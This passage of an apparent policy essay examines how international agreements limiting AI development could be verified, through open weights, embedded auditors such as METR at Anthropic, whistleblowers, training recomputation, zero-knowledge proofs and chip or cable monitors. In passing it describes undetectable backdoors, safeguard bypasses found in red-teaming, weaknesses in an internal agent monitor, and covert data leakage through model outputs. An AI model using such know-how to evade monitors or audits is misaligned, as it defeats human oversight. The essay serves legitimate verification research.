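The Chinese government could also order developers to close their models. The Straits Times reported in July 2026 that officials had discussed limits on overseas access to China's top models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*). That same month, Xi Jinping called for the encouragement of open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into Xi's call, because he also asked for security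 and control. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

Outsiders at least know that Qwen4-Max exists. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use some models internally and never release them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that such models matter even if everything the company releases is safe. If a company uses its best model to speed up its own research, decisions that outsiders cannot examine will determine what it releases later, and when.

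AI researchers seem to expect laboratories to withhold more of their models. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked whether laboratories would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep such models internal and only four expected a public release. This is a small sample of opinion, but it concerns the models that a limit on the pace of development would most need to cover.

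One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and distil it into cheaper models for customers. An open-weight developer could do the same and publish only a cheaper model. A test of shared ancestry might not reveal this, so outsiders might study the published model thoroughly and never learn that it was distilled from a stronger one.

### Abandoned runs and experiments

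Most of a developer's research computing does not go into the models it releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that publish most of their models, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over periods of about a year in 2024 and 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

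Z.ai spent $216 million, so on these figures about $189 million went to work that produced no published weights of its own. The estimates are rough. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and without that model's family the final runs' share at MiniMax falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computation is probably higher. Even so, publishing weights leaves most of the two Chinese companies' research computing hidden, much as secrecy does at OpenAI.

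Most of this hidden work is surely harmless, and much of it consists of small tests of ideas. But a developer that wanted to try a forbidden method would naturally start with an experiment, and might learn what it wanted to know without ever using the method in a product.

### What is missing from a released model's history

Developers save intermediate copies of the weights during training, partly so they can resume if something fails. An auditor could use these copies to see when a dangerous ability appeared and which stage of training produced it. Some promises are about the intermediate copies, such as a promise to pause and run safety tests as soon as a model in training reaches a certain score. A developer that broke this promise by testing only at the end could publish exactly the same weights as one that kept it.

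Outsiders cannot check most of what developers say about how they trained a model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* summarises Alibaba's description of Qwen3.8-Max, which is fairly informative about reinforcement learning. The model practised on tasks of different lengths in several kinds of software, and a grading system ran its code and judged its text and images against written criteria. The article lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Neither Alibaba's description nor the weights show whether the graders also penalised suspicious reasoning.

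In a later paper, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that a rigorous science of managing the risks of open-weight models needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Their clearest example is filtering dangerous material out of training data, which worked well in some experiments and badly in others. They find it hard to work out why, because developers often do not report how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. Developers who say they filtered their data may therefore have put in very different amounts of effort.

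The published model may also differ from the one that customers use. The version of Qwen3.8-Max on Alibaba's service accepts text, images and video, up to a million tokens at a time, while the downloadable version handles only text and has a shorter limit. Alibaba trained the model to check its own work by looking at it, so a tester who runs only the download may underestimate what the served model can do on long tasks. If Alibaba promised that "Qwen3.8-Max" stayed below some ceiling, it would have to specify which version it meant. Alibaba disclosed the difference, but another developer might not. Testers could send the same questions to the service and to their own copy, but different settings or added software could cause a mismatch as easily as different weights could.

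### What inspection can miss in the file itself

Testers may miss some of a model's behaviour even when they have a complete and genuine copy of its weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains certain simple classifiers can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient test will detect, even with the full weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not extend to language models.

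In practice, testers are more likely to miss an ability because they did not try hard enough to find it. A user can retrain an open model, edit it or merge it with another, and any of these changes may bring out abilities that the original did not show. Trying every combination is impractical, and Casper and colleagues report that there is no standard procedure for choosing among them. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful uses as a test before release.

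In experiments with filtered data, O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with almost no knowledge of dangerous pathogens could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Such a model would pass a test that examined only its own knowledge, but it might still give dangerous help to a user who had the right documents.

### How much reassurance does a clean result give?

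A simple calculation shows how much depends on models that nobody releases. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any real developer. Suppose that a developer has broken a promise. Let q be the chance that the violation shows in a model it releases, w the chance that testing then finds it, and h the chance of finding it in some other way, such as through an informant, if it does not show. The overall chance of detection is

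d = qw + (1 − q)h

With w = 0.8 and h = 0.1, d is 0.31 if q is 0.3, and 0.73 if q is 0.9. (The formula leaves out cases where testing fails and something else reveals the violation anyway, which would add very little here.)

Now suppose that a foreign government started with a 20% suspicion that the developer was cheating, and that nobody has found anything. If the tests never give false alarms, the remaining suspicion is

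0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8]

which is about 15% when q is 0.3 and 6% when q is 0.9. The table adds two possible improvements to the weaker case.

| Case | q | w | h | Chance of detection | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation seldom shows in a release | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 15% |
| Violation usually shows in a release | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 6% |
| Seldom shows, but testing is perfect | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 14% |
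| Seldom shows, but other detection is much better | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 9% |

When q is low, even perfect tests on the weights barely help, and a government would do much better to put its effort into other ways of finding violations. Improving w helps more than improving h by the same amount only when q is above 0.5.

The formula also gives the increase in detection from publishing weights. Suppose testers would find a visible violation 80% of the time with the weights, but only 30% of the time if they could use only the company's service. Publishing the weights then raises the chance of detection by 0.5q, which is 45 percentage points if q is 0.9 and 15 if q is 0.3. Loke and Casper's case is strong where q is high. For Amodei's secret military model, q is zero, so publication adds nothing.

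A real developer would try to lower q. If it knows that foreign testers examine everything it publishes, it can keep the violation to models that it will not publish, so better tests may lower q. However, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a large unreported training run would be unlikely if every public model matched a run that its developer had verifiably reported. That inference assumes that large runs normally end in a public model, which is reasonable for a company that has to earn back its costs from customers, but much less so for an army or for a laboratory that wants a model mainly to do its research. The interviewees who discussed internal models mentioned the pressure to sell, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Leaks and boasting would raise h even when nothing is released.

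### Which promises does a release put to the test?

Promises about releases have the highest q. If two countries agree that nobody will publish a model that scores above a certain level on a test of biological weapons knowledge, the only way to violate the agreement is to publish such a model, so q is 1 and verification depends on the quality of the test. Loke and Casper have this kind of standard in mind. A promise to run the test before release also has a high q, but its w is low because repeating the test cannot show whether the developer ran it.

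For promises about data, q depends on why a developer would cheat. If it used forbidden data to improve a product, the product would contain what the model learned from that data, so q would be high, although w might be modest because tests for training data are weak. If it wanted a model that could help design weapons, it would be unlikely to publish that model, so q would be low. The same promise can therefore have a high q for an ordinary company and a low q for a state programme.

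A developer can use a method throughout a released model's training without leaving any trace that testers know how to find. For a promise not to train against the model's visible reasoning, q may be close to 1 while w is close to zero. Limits on compute have a similar weakness, and if the limit also covers experiments and failed runs, most of what it restricts never reaches a release.

Limits on capability or pace are the hardest to classify. A ceiling on released models has a q of 1, but a ceiling on all models has a much lower q, because the main reason to break it may be to use the stronger model privately. Even if the developer eventually publishes that model, it may have been using it for months, and the other side would learn of the violation too late to respond. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accordingly treats the detection of covert projects as a separate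 task, with its own methods, from the monitoring of organisations that have declared their work.

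## Can auditors check a developer that keeps its weights secret?

A closed developer can let outsiders privately inspect material it will not publish. How much they can verify depends on their access. Someone who can read the training records and talk to staff can check promises that nobody could verify from the weights alone.

### Three levels of access

An auditor with the lowest level of access can send the model queries and study the answers, which shows roughly what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) had only slightly more access when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It could query the model for ten business days and see the model's reasoning. That left time for only a few tests, so METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire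 and an interview with one employee.

An auditor with query access may also never see the version that goes on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way past all the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and it may well have, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

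At the second level, the auditor works with the weights on the developer's own machines and takes no copy away. This allows every test possible on an open model, including retraining it to see whether a suppressed skill returns. A Chinese company could also have its open weights tested for shared ancestry with a closed American model. The auditor could bring the public file to the American developer's site, run the comparison there and leave with a single number. The auditor would still need some assurance that the developer had supplied the right model, and would learn little about its training.

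The third level adds access to staff, logs and training plans. The auditor can search the training data for forbidden protocols instead of inferring their presence from the model's behaviour. The auditor can also read the reinforcement learning instructions to see whether graders were told to penalise suspicious reasoning, and check the logs to see whether a safety test came before or after the decision to release.

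| Commitment | Queries only | Weights on the premises | Staff, logs and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data left out | What the model knows, but not where it learned it | Relearning and dataset inference tests, with their usual limits | A search of the data itself |
| Methods avoided | Almost nothing | Very little | Training code, grading instructions and interviews |
| Limits on compute | Almost nothing | The number of weights | Machine hours for each recorded run |
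| Limits on capability or pace | Ability of the model offered, with its safeguards on | Ability without safeguards, for each model supplied | Scores and dates for unreleased models |
| Tests before release | Whether the results look repeatable | Whether they are repeatable on the exact file | When the developer ran the tests and what it did about them |

Even at the third level, the developer writes the records. It could leave a project out of them, or run the project on machines the auditor does not know about. Full access therefore makes it much easier to check whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete.

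Many current promises are also too imprecise for an auditor to verify, even with full access. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that companies' claims about safety are generally too vague to confirm or disprove. To verify a slowdown, an auditor would need to know which training runs it covered, how long it lasted and how fast those runs would otherwise have gone.

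### Embedded evaluators

Most outside assessments have been brief visits. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. Anthropic immediately committed to it, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.

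The essay cites bank supervision as a precedent, since some regulators place supervisors inside large banks. The comparison supports the idea of continuing access. But bank supervisors work for the state, can demand documents by law, and stay whether or not the bank likes their findings, whereas evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation. Bank supervisors also keep most of what they see confidential. Citizens may accept this because the supervisors answer to their own government, but a foreign government has no such reason to accept it.

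On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

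It is less clear whether other laboratories have followed. The White House accord commits its signatories to outside assessment, but it is voluntary. METR lists no work at another company up to early November that resembles its work at Anthropic. The nearest is a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several. Other companies may have made arrangements with other evaluators, but a voluntary scheme does little for verification if only the most willing company takes part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed making auditing and embedded evaluators part of American law.

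### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the fullest test of deep access so far, published on 5 November, METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI itself. METR could not have done this from published weights, because much of the evidence concerned models that Anthropic had not released.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team also saw the dates on which models became available to most employees. Those dates let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public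 ones. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores to judge their abilities.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

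Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, the others alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times the earlier one. In interviews, one researcher said that with AI's help people now tried far more of the experiments they used to skip because they took a day or two to set up. Another thought that hiring mattered most. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

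This research is useful, but it would be a poor basis for enforcing a promise. Suppose Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.5 times its earlier pace. It would be in breach under the main estimate but not under the estimate using all developers' models, and METR's own range includes both possibilities. Even with weeks of access and a cooperative host, the team could not have determined whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

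METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate slightly under two, which it said was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. An auditor who checked only whether the public statement was true would have passed it, but METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

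METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

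Anthropic also dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. Of everything in the assessment, this check would have come closest to verifying a commitment about compute.

### What an outsider can still infer

Readers outside Anthropic can learn something from the report despite the redactions. METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to say when they depended on hidden evidence, so readers know where they are taking its judgment on trust. They can also repeat part of the benchmark analysis with public scores for released models. These terms are better than some earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review,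 which covered another part of its risk report. Anthropic used neither that veto nor its right to redact. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows, so they can learn little from a series of favourable ones.

METR's record of criticising its host is another reason to take it seriously. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from one of its models automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In November, METR again agreed that risks were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). These findings are more persuasive than the headline about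 speed, because Anthropic had less reason to want them. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), and investors may have been glad to hear that it was improving its models twice as fast.

A rival government can infer much less. Anthropic made the redactions to keep information from competitors, including China's developers, and so from readers like the Chinese government. Beijing would also have to consider whether Anthropic had shown METR everything relevant, and whether METR would report honestly on a matter of national advantage. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists need not rely on their judgment. But even then, Cotra writes, those scientists would generally have to trust that the evaluators are not lying. A government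 planning its defence may be unwilling to assume that.

Chinese officials might readily believe a report like METR's if it found that an American laboratory was speeding up, even with most of the evidence missing, because they would want to prepare for that anyway. But an agreement to slow down would require them to believe that the laboratory had kept to its limit, and to restrain their own developers on that basis. They would be unlikely to do so without more of the evidence.

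### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations, and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But the companies give it access and free use of their models, and it cannot do this work without that access. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. During the assessment, one member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. Such offers will be hard to avoid as long as laboratories want to hire the people best able to audit them.

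Accenture's position is weaker, since Anthropic chose it and pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would remove the most obvious pressure, but a company that can refuse an auditor access would still have considerable influence over it. A law that let a public body appoint the auditor, guaranteed access and prevented the company from ending the audit would do more.

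None of this would satisfy Beijing, because an auditor that answers to Washington is independent of Anthropic but not of the United States. Washington would have the same objection to a Chinese auditor at Alibaba or Moonshot. However, if a Chinese auditor reported on the abilities of an open model, American testers could download the model and check the report. After several such checks, they would have some basis for judging the auditor's honesty and skill, which might lend a little weight to its reports on unreleased models. Chinese testers could check an American auditor's report on a closed model only through the developer's service.

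An auditor from the rival country, or one chosen jointly, would be more credible but would alarm the host. Secrets could leak even through a domestic auditor. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. A laboratory worried about leaks through a domestic auditor is unlikely to welcome inspectors who may report to a foreign intelligence service. Cryptographic and hardware checks are attractive partly because they might let the other side confirm a fact without sending inspectors.

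### Employees as a source

A laboratory's staff already have the access that auditors ask for. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six layers of verification, and consider them the most ready to use because they need no new technology. A whistleblower can report any kind of violation, including a project that the company never showed its auditors. Interviewers can question people separately and look for inconsistencies. How well both methods work depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are, and how well they can lie.

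The number of people matters a great deal. If n people know of a violation and each has an independent chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance that at least one person reports a violation is about 10% with ten people and 87% with 200. If the developer picks its staff so carefully that p falls to 0.1%, the chance is only 18% even with 200 people. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues influence one another. Because the chance rises with the number of people who know, employees are a better check on a huge secret training run than on a forbidden training method, which two or three people could introduce by changing a grader's instructions. The number of witnesses may also shrink as AI does more of the work of setting up experiments.

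Legal protection can raise p. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to American authorities. But an engineer who took the same evidence to the Chinese embassy would probably face prosecution, so the Chinese government would learn of the violation only if the US government passed it on or the story became public. An agreement could create a protected channel for reporting to a joint body. Baker and colleagues favour narrow programmes that keep reports out of public view, which might make such a channel easier for both governments to accept.

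Foreign governments do learn of public resignations. Resigning involves personal sacrifice, so it is a fairly credible sign that something is wrong. But people who leave in protest tend to describe a company's priorities and culture, and confidentiality agreements discourage them from giving the technical details that would show a breach. The absence of resignations also does not show that a company is complying.

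Whistleblowing probably works better in the United States than in China. An American employee can go to a newspaper, a court or a member of Congress, while a Chinese employee would have few places to report a violation that the state had ordered. Baker and colleagues treat protecting whistleblowers from state suppression as a problem that any programme would have to solve. The difference between the countries is greatest for commercial laboratories. Staff in a classified American military programme would have security clearances and would risk prison for talking, so Beijing could not count on them to report violations either.

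Outsiders can examine a Chinese developer's published models, while an American laboratory's staff can more easily expose what it does in private. For ordinary companies, this partly offsets the difference in access to weights. But the two kinds of evidence help verify different commitments. The US government would learn more about finished models, and the Chinese government would learn more about methods and hidden projects, though only when someone chose to disclose them.

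## Can training be proved without revealing the model?

A developer can give a rival government evidence about its training without letting anyone read its records. It first commits to the records in a form that reveals nothing. Later, a computer that both governments have examined checks a random sample of the records and releases only the result. The main version of this idea is recomputation, which means rerunning part of the recorded training to see whether it produces the recorded weights.

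### Running part of the training again

Recomputation relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a standard formula computes from files of any size. Changing even one character of a file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash or make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a file's hash today without revealing the file, but cannot later pass off a different file as the original.

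*SciCheck* (2026) sets out a procedure for scientists to show that they carried out a training run, and a developer could follow the same steps. The developer would divide the run into segments, each covering a fixed number of weight updates. For every segment, it would save the weights at the start and end, the internal state of the training program, and a list of the data used. At regular intervals it would hash these files, hash the hashes in pairs until only one remained, and publish that one. This structure, a Merkle tree, would let the developer prove later that a segment belonged to the record by revealing only a few other hashes (about 14 for 10,000 segments). An AI agreement would also need hashes of the training code and the full dataset.

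The verifier chooses which segments to check only after the developer has published the hash. *SciCheck* bases the choice on a random number that did not exist when the hash was published, such as the next entry in a public ledger. Otherwise the developer could do honest work on the segments it expected the verifier to choose and invent the rest.

For each chosen segment, the developer gives the saved files to a facility that both sides trust. The facility checks that the files match the published hash, loads the starting weights and repeats the updates with the recorded code and data. If the record is accurate, the facility should end up with almost the same weights as the developer did.

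The match is usually not exact, because chips round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. *SciCheck* therefore measures how far the rerun ends from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

e = ‖w_rerun − w_recorded‖ / ‖w_recorded − w_start‖

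If e is close to zero, the record is probably true. If it is near 1, the rerun missed the recorded end point by about as much as the whole segment moved. The parties have to agree in advance on the largest e they will accept. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme for paying someone else to train a model, sets this tolerance by experiment and withholds payment if any sampled interval fails.

A tolerance loose enough to avoid flagging honest developers would also let small violations through. Software that always adds numbers in the same order would help with both problems. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that DeepSeek has published such software for one of its large models, apparently with little loss of speed.

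### What a random sample can catch

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the segments are false, checking 50 at random gives about a 92% chance of finding at least one false segment. That chance hardly depends on the total number of segments. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would catch misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% probability, however many records there are.

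This requires little extra computing. Suppose a developer divides a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP into 10,000 segments. Repeating 50 of them takes 0.5% of the original compute, or a little over a day on 1,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Storage is a bigger problem. The saved state of a model with a trillion weights takes up roughly 10 terabytes, so 10,000 copies would need about 100 petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces this burden by choosing segments after each pass through the data and letting the researcher delete the saved states for the rest. Language models go through most of their pretraining data about once, so an AI agreement would need more frequent selection. Deletion also prevents anyone from returning to an unchecked segment if a suspicion arises later.

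But a run in which 5% of the segments are false contains a large violation. How much a sample can catch depends heavily on the kind of promise. A developer that used twice the compute it declared would have to fit the whole run into half as many updates, so most segments would fail. If only half failed, five checks would catch the developer 97% of the time.

Forbidden data is much harder to catch. Ten thousand laboratory protocols of 5,000 fragments each come to 50 million fragments. If a run of 30 trillion fragments is divided into 10,000 segments, each segment holds 3 billion, so the developer could put all the protocols in one segment and record harmless data for it. Fifty checks would have a 0.5% chance of selecting that segment. Even then, the rerun would reveal the false record only if the protocols had moved the weights by more than the tolerance.

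Promises about methods are probably somewhere in between. For example, published weights cannot confirm a promise not to penalise a model for suspicious-looking reasoning. The facility would hold the recorded grading code, so its staff or an agreed program could look for the penalty there. If the developer had used code other than what it recorded, reruns of the affected segments should fail. Changing how a model reasons would probably take much of its reinforcement learning, and a verifier could check that stage more heavily than pretraining. A foreign government would then have evidence that did not depend on trusting an auditor or on an employee reporting a breach.

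Reinforcement learning is harder to rerun because outside software or other models respond to the model's attempts, and their responses can vary between runs. The record would have to include both the attempts and the responses. The facility would then need a separate test of whether the model would have produced those attempts.

### What the scheme assumes

Recomputation's most important assumption is that the developer recorded all its computation. Even a perfect record of one run doesn't show whether the developer did a second run on other machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes "compute accounting" to address part of this problem. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier confirms samples of it. The operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

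The margin has to be very small. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the operator can account for 42 million, or 97%, the remainder could still supply about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed above, almost a fifth of the example run. The register also leaves out any data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

The record must also start from either random weights generated by a recorded recipe or another model whose own history is verified. The final hash of each segment must then match the starting hash of the next. The facility can check all these links without rerunning any training, which makes it hard to add unrecorded training between segments.

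A successful rerun shows that the declared data and code produced the declared weights, but not that the data and code were acceptable. Someone still has to search the data for forbidden material and read the code, although an agreed program could do the search inside the facility and release only the result. Baker and colleagues say that recognising code and data designed to fool partial reruns is an open problem.

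The facility itself is another problem, since it would hold some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. Scher and Thiergart describe computing infrastructure that both countries trust as "a tall order". Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests it could be a very secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee jointly. The developer trains on its own hardware, which produces the commitments, and later brings the data to the neutral centre. There the commitments are used to confirm that the developer has brought the right data, and the verifier's tests run without exposing it. The tests also stay private, because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions beforehand could train its model to pass.

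*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system meant to work without any chip that both sides must trust. Each side relies on simple devices it made itself, several different machines repeat the same calculation, and guards and sensors watch the building. The draft assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so the verifier needs only one safeguard to catch it once. The assumption is reasonable for a state that values the agreement.

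The draft also raises a problem that better cryptography would not solve, which is that a failed check might come from cheating, a faulty memory chip or a mistake in the checking software. If the verifier treats every failure as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, cheating is no longer risky. The parties would need to measure the normal rate of failures beforehand and agree on how much more the developer must disclose after each failure.

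### Replacing the shared facility with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without giving anyone else access to it. The developer translates a computation into a huge set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows secret numbers satisfying all of them. The verifier can check the proof quickly and learns nothing about the numbers. For training, the secret numbers would include the data and the weights, and the equations would describe the updates to the weights.

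Producing such proofs takes a great deal of computing, but checking them takes little. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only training a small add-on to an existing model while the model's main weights stay unchanged. Proving one training step on 2,048 fragments took about 17 seconds with a smaller add-on and 31 seconds with a larger one. Checking a proof took less than a hundredth of a second for one step and about 0.2 seconds for the whole run.

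Proving the training of a model on 30 trillion fragments would take one machine about 7,900 years at 17 seconds for every 2,048 fragments. The true figure would be far higher, because pretraining updates all the weights and frontier models are very large. A developer that had already committed to its records could cut the 7,900 machine-years to about 40 by proving only a sample of 50 out of 10,000 segments. The *System overview* draft keeps zero-knowledge proofs as its second choice, to replace the checking facility if the technology matures.

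*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only how well a committed model predicts text that the auditor chooses after the commitment. It does not prove that training happened in any particular way, because it leaves out the part of the computation that adjusts the weights. Producing proofs takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, and checking takes under half a second.

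Such proofs could still be useful, because tests for whether a set of documents was in the training data need this measurement. A closed developer could use the proofs to undergo tests that are now mainly a risk to open-weight developers. If each document needed one proof, testing 2,000 documents on a 13-billion-weight model would take about three days, and a frontier model would take much longer. The results would have the same limits as those from an open model.

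Some Chinese commentators are interested in this approach. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Cryptography can do this for small computations, but not yet for the full training of a frontier model.

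### Monitoring the chips and the cables

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, already support confidential computing. The chip encrypts what it is processing, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and signs a statement of which program it loaded. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

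Even if its security were intact, a chip's signature would be an awkward basis for an agreement between the United States and China. The signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip, and Beijing has little reason to rely on an American manufacturer to expose an American laboratory. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Inspecting a finished chip for hidden changes is extremely difficult, and nobody can patch a chip that has them. Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any method, but the countries might have to replace many of their existing chips first.

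Cankaya and colleagues propose a network monitor that can be added to existing data centres and hashes all the traffic entering or leaving. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the developer keeps the traffic and must later produce any part the verifier picks. Glass splitters on the cable let each side watch the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it, so neither has to trust the other's processors. A developer that did undeclared work inside the data centre would find it hard to get the results out without leaving a trace in the hashes.

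The main gap is that a dishonest operator could hide information in the natural variation of a model's answers. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, a centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would close most of the gap. The design also assumes that no other channel leads out of the building, which only physical guarding can ensure. As of mid-2026 the design had not been built. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months.

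A third kind of monitor measures electric current. A chip draws current in a different pattern when training a model than when answering questions, and a sensor clamped to the supply cable can detect the difference without access to the software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 chip. The monitor was built using only recordings of the declared work (answering questions and standing idle) and designed to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

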